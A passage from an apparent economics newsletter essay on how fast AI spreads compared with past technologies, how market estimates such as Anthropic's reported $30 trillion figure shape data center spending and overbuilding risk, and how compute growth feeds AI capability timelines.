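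Electricity is the most common comparison. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economist Paul David, compared computers with electric power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Inventors had a practical light bulb by 1879, yet only 3% of American homes had electric lighting by the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work. Electric motors supplied roughly 5% of factory power around 1900 and about half around 1920.

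Much of the delay came from the design of factory buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners put up buildings of several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines where the shafts ran. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with one large motor, kept the shafts and saved a little fuel. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor, because a factory could then spread over a single floor and arrange its machines in the order of the work. But few owners would tear down a sound building to make that change, so the new layout spread mostly as companies built new factories.

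*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the resulting jump in American manufacturing productivity to the years after World War I, about four decades after the first power stations. The new factories needed less capital as well as less labor.

Measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern that economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm where 100 people produce $10 million of goods a year might adopt AI and assign ten of them to cleaning up data, rewriting procedures and training the others. Output drops to $9 million with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten people are producing something valuable, a better-organized firm, but statisticians don't count it because nobody buys it. Two years later the same 100 people produce $12 million a year,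 and measured productivity is 20% higher than at the start.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss a technology for poor early results, but it is also an easy excuse for one that will never raise productivity, because the first years look the same in both cases. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. This could be the bottom of a J-curve or a sign that AI doesn't do much. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

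The usual source for evidence on many technologies at once is *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). It covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, adds computing and clean-energy technologies and puts the average lag at 41 years.

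Neither average is a sensible forecast for AI. The lag measures how long a country takes to first adopt an invention, and much of it comes from the time when technology spread by steamship and telegraph. In most countries, anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

How heavily people use a technology once they have it is more relevant to AI. The World Intellectual Property Organization's paper found that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as rich ones. A wage-based estimate that applies American adoption to the pay of the whole world will therefore be too high, at least for a long time. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that a technology's spread no longer followed a logistic curve once it was measured by how much each adopter used it. The number of households with a telephone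 stops rising when every household has one, but the number of calls can keep growing for decades.

### Tractors and telephone exchanges

Applying the wage-based method to an old technology can show what share of the wage bill its makers eventually earned. The historical figures are rough, but the share for tractors is far enough from 100% that the imprecision doesn't matter much.

In 1910, before tractors were common, about 13.5 million people worked on American farms. Most were family members who drew no wage, but a hired hand earned roughly $30 a month, and at that rate the labor of all 13.5 million was worth about $4.9 billion a year. A forecaster who sized markets by the wages a technology could replace would have estimated the market for farm machines at that amount.

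Farm censuses counted about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 920,000 in 1930. If a tractor lasted ten years, farmers bought about 92,000 a year during the 1920s. At around $1,000 per tractor, they spent $92 million a year. Consumer prices had risen by about 80% since 1910, so the 1910 wage base was worth about $8.8 billion in 1920s dollars, and annual tractor sales were roughly 1% of it. By the late 1950s farms had about 4.5 million tractors. With a life of 15 years and a typical price of $2,000, sales were about $600 million a year, or 4% of the 1910 wage base at late-1950s prices.

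Farmers also bought combines, plows and fuel, so the machinery industry as a whole earned several times as much as tractor makers did. But tractors took over much of their work from the roughly 25 million horses and mules on American farms, so part of the money spent on tractors had previously gone to hay and oats. Even if the real sales were double these estimates, tractor makers never earned a tenth of the wages. The forecaster would still have been right about the labor, since by 1960 about 7 million people worked on farms, little more than half the number in 1910, and they grew far more food.

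Competition explains part of the gap. In 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of his Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and rivals had to respond. Another part comes from selling machines outright. Suppose a machine saves $1,000 of wages a year for 20 years. A buyer who wants a 10% annual return would pay at most about $8,500 for it. That averages $425 a year, so even a monopolist charging that maximum would collect only about 43% of the wages saved. AI companies don't face this limit, because they charge customers for use as it happens instead of for 20 years of savings in advance.

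The automatic telephone exchange is a closer match to AI, since it automated an office job. Operators had connected each call by hand, and they made up more than half the workforce of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. In 1920 AT&T was the country's largest employer, with roughly 1% of all workers, according to the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. That suggests about 200,000 operators. If each earned $900 a year, a wage-based estimate would have put the market for automatic exchanges at $180 million a year.

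Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889 and offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies. Bell did not reply, according to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed. Its managers thought operators gave better and more flexible service, and they disliked making customers dial. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919. It mechanized more than half of its network between 1920 and 1940 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020, *Answering the Call of Automation*). It replaced its last local operators in 1978, on an island off California.

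A second study by Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examines why this took nearly a century. One reason it gives is that operators did more than connect calls, and much of the business had grown up around them. Another is that the cost of connecting calls by hand rises disproportionately as a city gains subscribers, because every new subscriber may want to talk to any of the others. Automatic exchanges slowed this growth in costs, so they paid off in big cities long before they did in small towns. The Depression and World War II delayed adoption further.

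AT&T bought most of its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric, so there are no market sales from which to measure the sellers' revenue. But the method above gives an upper limit. Mechanizing half the network would have saved $90 million a year, based on the 1920 wage bill. AT&T might have paid up to $770 million for that, or $38 million a year over the two decades, about a fifth of operators' pay in 1920. The true figure could be higher if we count the operators AT&T would have hired as the number of calls grew, but it is probably lower, since manufacturers rarely collect the full value of a machine.

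The forecaster's worst mistake would have been about timing. To an investor in 1920 who wanted 10% a year, a dollar arriving in 1940 was worth 15 cents, so a market only half-developed after 20 years would have been worth little.

### How far AI has spread

Measures of AI adoption in the United States range from three-quarters of adults to a few percent of working time. One Danish study tests whether adoption has affected pay.

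| What the figure counts | Latest value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who have tried generative AI | 75% | Published November 2026 |
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use it | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | October 19 to November 1, 2026 |
| Work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
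| Work hours saved by it | 2.1% | August 2026 |
| Effect on earnings in exposed jobs in Denmark | None found | Through December 2024 |

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reports the highest figure and also found that 30% of adults use generative AI every day. Having tried a chatbot once is weak evidence of a market. The figures for users, workers and hours come from a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, published in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

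The Census Bureau asks up to 200,000 firms about AI every two weeks. The share that had used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to tables compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Comparisons over a longer period are risky because the bureau has changed its question twice. It asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it broadened the question to any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) found that, since October 19, 2026, an executive order has made the bureau ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The share hardly changed after the rewording, so firms seem to have understood the new term.

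Other estimates of AI use by firms are much higher. About 69% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said their firm uses AI. More than half of the customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, paid for AI in September, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, incorrectly reports this as more than half of all businesses.

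Most of the remaining gap comes from firm size, because big firms use AI more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of all workers. If one company with 910 employees uses AI and nine companies with ten employees each don't, 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of people work at a firm that has. By late 2025, 18% of firms had adopted AI, and an estimated 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had. Both figures can be right, but neither is the adoption share in the formula.

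*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyzes a Census supplement in which 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people in most occupations use AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half the workers do.

Hours of use are the closest measure of *a*, the share of exposed work that people do with AI. For every 100 hours people work, they spend 5.3 using AI and save 2.1, so the same tasks would have taken 7.4 hours without it. AI therefore cuts the time those tasks take by 28%, close to Acemoglu's 27%. If AI can do or speed up 40% of work, as in the running example, people already use it for about 18% of the exposed work, compared with the 50% assumed in the example.

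Saving 2.1% of working time in a country that spends $16 trillion a year on labor is worth about $336 billion a year, but employers have mostly kept paying those wages. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to records of their pay and hours. Most employers had started chatbot projects and workers reported benefits, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out effects larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the time saved at about 3%.

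The Danish records stop in December 2024, before agents were good enough to do long tasks alone, so they are dated evidence about 2026. American firms gave similar answers a year later. In the Census supplement quoted in Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their employment over six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Slower hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI remains the main sign of displacement.

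### Three curves for one technology

Fitting a logistic curve to these numbers gives an estimate of when AI will reach half its market, but the date depends on which number one picks.

The share of firms using AI in Census data rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months. If every firm eventually adopts AI, that rise fits a curve that takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. On that curve, half of all firms would be using AI by the end of 2028.

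Hours saved give a slower curve. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, uses survey data to put them at 1.4% of working time in late 2024 and 2.1% in August 2026. The ceiling would be about 11% if AI helped with all of the exposed work and saved 28% of the time spent on it. A curve through the two points takes about 16 years and reaches half the ceiling around the beginning of 2032. Ending the data in spring 2026, when the figure was 2.2%, shortens the curve to 13 years. If better models doubled the ceiling, the halfway point would move to about 2035, but it would then represent twice as much time saved.

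The share of workers who use generative AI for their job barely changed between November 2025 (40.7%) and August 2026 (40.5%), so it gives no useful adoption curve. Weekly use rose in between, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, so the August survey may have drawn an unlucky sample or caught people on vacation. Still, nine months without growth is odd when sellers such as Anthropic were growing so fast.

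The new money most likely came from people who already used AI and began to use far more of it, which the survey is badly suited to measure. It asks how many more hours people would have needed last week without AI, and the highest answer they can choose is "more than 4". A programmer whose agents did 30 hours of work gives the same answer as one who saved five hours. The survey therefore probably underestimates the hours saved by the heaviest users, who account for most of the spending. It may overestimate the hours saved by everyone else, since people are poor judges of the time they save.

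### Normal technology

The best-known case for slow diffusion is the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that AI's effects will arrive over decades, because companies, laws and habits change slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

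Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI models, the products companies build with them, and changes in how people work. A model can pass a medical exam years before a hospital lets it make decisions, because the hospital has to know how often it fails and who is responsible when it does. Where mistakes are dangerous, this caution is deliberate and often required by law. They also object to early comparisons between chatbots and personal computers. A computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot can be free, so similar adoption rates don't show similar commitment, and people spent few hours using chatbots.

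That objection has held up fairly well. Bick and colleagues now find that generative AI took a third as long as the PC to reach about the same share of workers, but it still saves only 2.1% of work hours.

AI may spread faster than older technologies because it faces fewer of the obstacles that slowed them. A factory owner needed a new building, a farmer needed $1,000, and AT&T needed exchanges, dial telephones and customers who knew how to use them. Someone who wants to use AI already owns a computer, and the expensive equipment is in someone else's data center. Employees can start without asking anyone. New companies can also organize around AI from the first day without waiting for an old factory to wear out, so they could put pressure on slower rivals much sooner than the builders of electric factories did. Yotzov and colleagues do find higher AI use at younger firms.

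Unlike a tractor, AI can do some of the work of installing itself. An agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, convert old files and answer the staff's questions. But this speeds up only part of the job. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million on adopting a claims agent: $4 million on software, $3 million on training staff and rewriting procedures, and $3 million on legal review and audits. If AI cuts the software cost by 90%, the total falls to $6.4 million. The insurer still has to persuade its regulator and reorganize its claims department, and those steps may take as long as before.

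The faster case looks right for software development. The work is already on a computer, tests can check much of it, and the people who use the agents know how to install them. Allen suggests that heavy use of tokens in a few such fields could justify a lot of investment, even if most workers barely use AI. Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while the share of Americans using AI at work hardly changed, which is roughly what we would expect if he is right.

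For most other work, Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the data better so far. Hours saved have risen by about 0.4 percentage points a year since late 2024. They would have to rise by about 0.9 points a year for adoption to reach the running example's 50% by the summer of 2030, if the time saving stays at today's level.

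## How market estimates reach capital spending

Workers say that AI saves them about 2% of their time, but companies are building data centers for many times today's use. A bad market estimate could do the most damage through capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as data centers and chips, because they can't get that money back if a data center sits half empty.

A market estimate leads to data center construction in five steps. A company describes its market to investors, the investors value the company, the company raises money from them, it signs contracts for computing, and someone builds the data centers. Anthropic went through all five in 2026, so its $30 trillion estimate is a good test of how much such figures affect capital spending.

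### From the pitch to the contract

The figure clearly belonged to the pitch, since Anthropic reportedly meant it to justify both its valuation and its infrastructure spending.

The $30 trillion market estimate seems to have had little effect on the valuation. The estimate stayed the same between August and November, while the valuation fell from the $2 trillion under discussion to $1.5 trillion after investors learned that growth was slowing. This fits what Brunicki told Nolan, that professional investors forecast about five years of revenue from a company's current markets, contracts and planned products.

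Professional investors can still pay high prices. Nolan recalls that in October 1999, the 199 internet companies Morgan Stanley tracked were worth $450 billion on sales of $21 billion, or 21 times sales. Anthropic's offering price was 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. But the 1999 companies were losing 30 cents on each dollar of sales, while Anthropic had an operating loss of about 3 cents.

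Small investors may have taken the $30 trillion estimate more literally. If their enthusiasm raised the offering price by 10%, the estimate would account for about $7 billion of the $81.3 billion that CBS News reported. That is under 2% of what Anthropic has agreed to spend on computing.

Anthropic also raised most of its money before the figure became public. By the end of June, two months earlier, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Some of its funding depends on the computing contracts. Cape Fear Advisors describes a credit facility from Amazon that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity to Anthropic, so in that case the contract came before the money.

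The size of Anthropic's contracts is the best evidence of how much it expects to sell. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) uses a September draft of the prospectus to list four obligations that Anthropic can't easily cancel: $111.1 billion to Google by July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, $31.4 billion to Microsoft by May 2033, and $161.2 billion for five-year leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom. If the payments are spread evenly, they total about $63 billion a year while all four obligations are running.

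In the second quarter Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. At that ratio, $63 billion of computing supports about $130 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic also buys capacity elsewhere, so this is consistent with its hope of nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade. If it expected to win even 5% of a $30 trillion market, it would need about $720 billion of computing a year. The contracts fit its revenue target but are far too small for a 5% share of that market.

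They are still a large bet. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter pace, the fixed payments would take 93 cents of every dollar.

### Why the totals run from $518 billion to $800 billion

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by almost $300 billion, partly because they come from several versions of the prospectus: drafts that reporters saw in September and October, the public filing of October 26, and a later amendment. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that the table of contractual obligations in the public filing was blank, so readers had to add up amounts from the text.

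The lowest of the main totals is Almazora's $518 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a range that starts at $542 billion. Parekh put the total in the October draft at $750 billion and, a week later, the total in the public filing at about $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a much smaller figure, $276.2 billion, which covers only the minimum that Anthropic must pay three cloud companies.

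| Total | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276 billion | Amended filing | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) |
| $518 billion | September draft | The four fixed obligations, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI, and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD |
| $542 to $567 billion | Public filing | $417 billion starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125 to $150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 |
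| $750 billion | October draft | The September list, up to $86 billion for the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Public filing | Probably the October list with a larger SpaceX deal |

The September, October and $800 billion totals are roughly consistent. Adding $86 billion and $150 billion to the September figure gives $754 billion. The SpaceX deals then grew from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion and the Google Cloud contract by about $4 billion, which brings the sum to $794 billion.

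Forlini's range is harder to place, because it comes from the same filing as the $800 billion. The article gives the SpaceX deals and $125.2 billion of rent on five-year leases as separate items. If they come on top of the range, the total is $788 billion to $813 billion, so the two readings may differ only in what they add up. The $125.2 billion excludes interest and could be the same Broadcom leases that other reports put at $161 billion. Interest of roughly 10% a year would explain the gap. (Fried's $637 billion lies between the totals in the table, and the published amounts don't show exactly what it includes.)

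If AI demand collapsed, Anthropic would still owe the $276 billion and the $161 billion of leases, or about $437 billion. Most of the xAI agreement can end with 90 days' notice. The $800 billion is closer to the capacity Anthropic would like to use if demand keeps growing. Sean adds that the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity, so a late data center also delays the payments.

### Who builds and who borrows

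Other companies put up most of the buildings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compiles capital spending figures for the five largest builders as of June 2026.

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
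| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 column shows the companies' own forecasts, except for Microsoft's figure, which comes from analysts because the company publishes no forecast in its filings. No company had given an official figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that column from signed contracts, leases and revenue forecasts. The totals cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May.

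The 2026 total equals 2.4% of US GDP, though some of the spending happens abroad. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

The labs' contracts partly explain these plans. Wachter and Wachter base Amazon's 2027 figure partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its chips. A lab signs contracts based on its revenue forecast, and the cloud company counts those contracts as expected revenue and builds to meet them. If the lab's forecast is wrong, the error also affects the cloud company, which may have borrowed to build.

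Borrowing has grown with the spending. Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing program in February 2026, and Google announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Long leases work much like debt, because the company must pay whether or not it has customers. Microsoft's leases signed but not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that Oracle had $248 billion of data center leases running 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five. If Oracle pays evenly over 17 years, about $175 billion of the rent falls due after a five-year customer could have left.

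Investment firms lend to the labs' suppliers too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of roughly $36 billion that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging. A company created for the deal would borrow the money, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would guarantee part of the chips' later value to the lenders who are repaid first. Lenders holding $4.5 billion of lower-ranking notes would take losses before them. All these lenders need Anthropic to pay its rent and the chips to keep some value afterwards, but they don't need a $30 trillion market.

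### Five companies in one market

Companies can together build too much even if each plans sensibly from its own revenue forecast. Suppose five companies all correctly expect AI computing to become a market of $1 trillion a year. Each plans to win 30% of it, which is ambitious but not absurd for a strong company. Each therefore builds enough data centers to earn $300 billion a year, at a fixed cost of $180 billion a year. Together they have built enough to earn $1.5 trillion a year, or 150% of the market.

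| Each company, per year | As planned | Equal shares | Equal shares, prices 15% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the market | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Revenue | $300 billion | $200 billion | $170 billion |
| Fixed cost | $180 billion | $180 billion | $180 billion |
| Profit | $120 billion | $20 billion | −$10 billion |

The last column is somewhat pessimistic, because lower prices would attract more customers. But companies with a third of their capacity unused have a strong incentive to cut prices.

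Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran named this the "big market delusion" in a 2020 article. They argue that founders and investors are overconfident about their own companies, and that the prospect of a huge market makes this overconfidence easy to justify. Investors then price competitors as if most of them will win. One of their cases was online advertising, where share prices in 2015 implied more revenue than the whole market seemed likely to provide. The market did become very large, but Google and Meta collect most of the revenue.

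An inflated market estimate makes the delusion harder to spot. If the five companies in the example say their market is $30 trillion, a plan for $300 billion needs only 1% of it, and all five plans together need 5%, so nobody would think to check whether the shares add up to more than 100%. This is probably the most harmful effect of a very large TAM, and it can happen even if nobody believes the number.

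By Damodaran's estimates, AI companies' share prices in August already failed this test, since they required $5 trillion of revenue from a market of $3 trillion to $4 trillion. It is harder to know whether the data center plans also fail it, because the cloud companies don't publish the market shares they plan for.

Managers also have a reason to build even when they suspect there will be too much capacity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in 2025, while admitting that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate.

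Suppose a company is considering an extra $100 billion of data centers. If it doesn't build them and demand is strong, it loses $400 billion of future profit to rivals. If it builds them and demand is weak, it loses $60 billion after reusing or selling some of the equipment. Building then pays off on average if the chance of strong demand is above 13%. So a company could build even if it thinks a glut is much more likely than strong demand, and its rivals could all reason the same way. Economists have known about this kind of race since at least 1980, when Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that companies competing for a winner-take-all prize can together spend more on research than the prize justifies.

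### What the spending implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter instead use the investment figures to estimate how productive AI has become. They reason that large companies would not invest this much unless they expected to earn it back, so the amount invested shows what the companies believe.

1. The five builders invested $155 billion in 2022, before the boom. AI equipment is assumed to lose a quarter of its value each year, and the 2022 investment to have just replaced what wore out. The stock of equipment was therefore $155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion.
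2. A company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar earns only the return its investors require. In the model, this means that the ideal stock rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity doubles, so does the stock.
3. Investment from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. That is enough to enlarge the stock 2.69 times, to about $1,667 billion. The growth itself takes $1,047 billion, replacing worn-out equipment takes $155 billion in the first year, and it takes another $1,250 billion over the next three.

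Productivity in the AI sector must have risen about 2.7 times. The sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so this adds about 5% to GDP by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter call this an order of magnitude above the task-based estimates, which is true of Acemoglu's original one. But 5% by 2030 is about 0.8 points a year, the same as the highest result from rerunning his calculation with 2026 inputs. So the two methods agree fairly well if AI spreads quickly.

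The paper's higher numbers depend on further booms of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of such a boom in each of two years. They saw no better guess because forecasts of when AI will match people vary so widely. Only the first row of the table below comes from the investment data.

| Scenario | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy | AI sector's output reaches $30 trillion a year |
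|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (no further boom) | 25% | 5% | 8% | Around 2071 |
| Transformative (one more) | 50% | 20% | 19% | Around 2055 |
| Singularity (two more) | 25% | 58% | 39% | Around 2040 |

The last column suggests how far today's spending is from the market figures in the prospectuses. Even in the fastest scenario, the AI sector takes until about 2040 to produce as much in a year as the market Anthropic described. (The paper also traces SpaceX's $22.7 trillion line to the Digital Cooperation Organization's estimate of the digital economy, which supports the newsletter's reconstruction.)

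The 2.7 figure falls to about 2.0 without the 2027 estimates, and rises to about 4.4 if only half of the 2022 spending was related to AI.

A bigger problem is that the method measures what managers believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, writing that if the productivity gain never arrives, the buildout will be the "largest misallocation of capital in history". To account for the race between companies, they also apply the calculation to each one separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied increases range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, and they conclude that the implied gain is large either way.

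That check doesn't solve the problem, because the model assumes that a company expands only when its equipment has become more productive. A real company might also expand because it hopes to take customers from the other four. If it plans to go from 20% of the market to 54%, it needs 2.7 times as much equipment even with no gain in productivity. Every company can hope for this at once, so the 2.7 probably includes some of the big market delusion, and citing it as a reason to keep investing would be circular.

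### PIMCO's sum

PIMCO, an investment manager known mainly for bonds, worked from spending to wages in 2025. It started with $200 billion of spending on servers, which buys about 570,000 at $350,000 each. If each server produces 2,000 tokens a second and runs half the time, they could serve 4.9 billion people who use about 10,000 tokens a day. At $20 a month per person, the industry would earn about $1.2 trillion a year, equal to 4% of US GDP.

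PIMCO then estimated that labor's share of US national income would have to fall by about 4 percentage points to justify that cost, if saving on labor were the only benefit. That share fell by about 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when American manufacturing moved abroad.

PIMCO compares payments from 4.9 billion users, more than half of the people on Earth, with the income of the United States alone. Those payments, $1.2 trillion, are 1% of world output of $120 trillion. But the calculation could understate how much pay AI would have to replace, because it assumes that customers pay AI companies everything they save, a price ratio of 1. At the support example's ratio of 0.17, $1.2 trillion in fees would correspond to $7 trillion in replaced wages, which is hard to imagine within a few years.

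PIMCO concluded that investors must be counting on more than cheaper labor. It read the valuations as assuming that AI will also lead to new products and ideas, and that AI companies will collect some of the value these create. Its calculation is partly out of date, because the five builders now plan to spend almost four times $200 billion in a year, and agents use far more tokens than people chatting with AI do.

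### Railways and fiber

Wachter and Wachter consider the railway boom the closest precedent. American track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890 and peaked at 254,000 in 1916. GDP per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. About 63% of the peak mileage eventually went out of use, but mostly decades later, when cars and highways took the traffic. Wachter and Wachter conclude that overbuilding is normal in such booms and doesn't cancel the gains.

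That seems right for the country, but investors did worse. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of American track went into receivership, a form of bankruptcy. The trains mostly kept running, and the shareholders and lenders took the losses.

In telecommunications, a bad market figure helped start network construction. In the late 1990s WorldCom, then one of the largest American telephone companies, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

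Phone companies and their lenders could use a growth rate directly in a construction plan, which nobody can do with a TAM. Several companies laid fiber along the same routes, and by 2002 they were using only a few percent of it. WorldCom and Global Crossing both went bankrupt that year. But fiber lasts for decades, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it to carry video and cloud computing.

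AI chips won't last as long as fiber. At the 25% annual depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume, a chip keeps 24% of its value after five years, so a company that buys a bankrupt rival's data center in 2031 will get a useful building and power connection, but old chips. One advantage of the chips' short life is that a glut of them would end much sooner than the glut of fiber did.

Another difference is that most of the fiber was dark when the boom ended, while in 2026 AI companies have been short of computing.

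### When expectations are too low

The five builders spent about $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023, and a cautious planner in 2023 could easily have expected spending to stay at that level. Their 2026 forecast is five times as large. Plans have also kept rising during the year. Meta raised its 2026 forecast from $115–135 billion in January to $125–145 billion in April.

Underestimating demand is expensive as well. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". In the third quarter, when it was renting expensive short-term capacity, its computing costs rose from 48 cents to about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. At the earlier ratio it would have spent about $1.7 billion less, more than three times its operating loss for the quarter. The shortage probably explains only part of the rise, since some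 may come from training new models, but it probably cost Anthropic sales too.

This is evidence against the view that companies have already built too much. Companies can also invest too little for ordinary reasons. Wachter and Wachter mention managers who dislike risk or stick to old habits, and firms that hold back capacity to protect a monopoly.

But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of one in 2030. Anthropic was cutting prices in the same quarter that it ran short, so customers evidently had alternatives. Shortages can also lead to gluts, because every company responds to the same shortage by ordering capacity that takes years to arrive. Anthropic's later orders, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, start between 2028 and 2031. By then, the five largest builders will have spent more than $1.8 trillion in 2026 and 2027, if their plans hold.

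## How spending forecasts enter safety planning

The data centers that serve Anthropic's customers also train its next models, so a spending forecast is indirectly a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Governments, safety researchers and the labs plan around timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Many timelines assume that spending will keep growing. If investors pay for that growth because they overestimate the market, those timelines are wrong too.

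### From dollars to ability

Spending affects AI's abilities mainly through effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of AI, puts the cost of an Nvidia H100 chip at about $30,000 and its capacity at roughly 3 × 10²² calculations a year, or 10¹⁸ per dollar. If a new training method needs half as many calculations for the same result, each calculation counts double, and a dollar buys 2 × 10¹⁸ effective calculations.

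Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Training costs rose 3.5 times a year, and performance per dollar has risen about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, close to the observed 5, and higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings in compute.

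Suppose compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes log 1,000 ÷ log 13.5, or about 2.7 years. If spending stops growing, compute grows only because chips get cheaper. If that growth is 1.35-fold a year and algorithms improve at the same rate as before, the same gain takes about 4.9 years.

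Epoch AI's newer figures (5 times a year with growing spending, 1.49 times without) shorten these to 2.6 and 4.6 years. The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models trained between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, found 16 to 60 times a year for models catching up to an ability others have already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with a likely range of 2 to 50.

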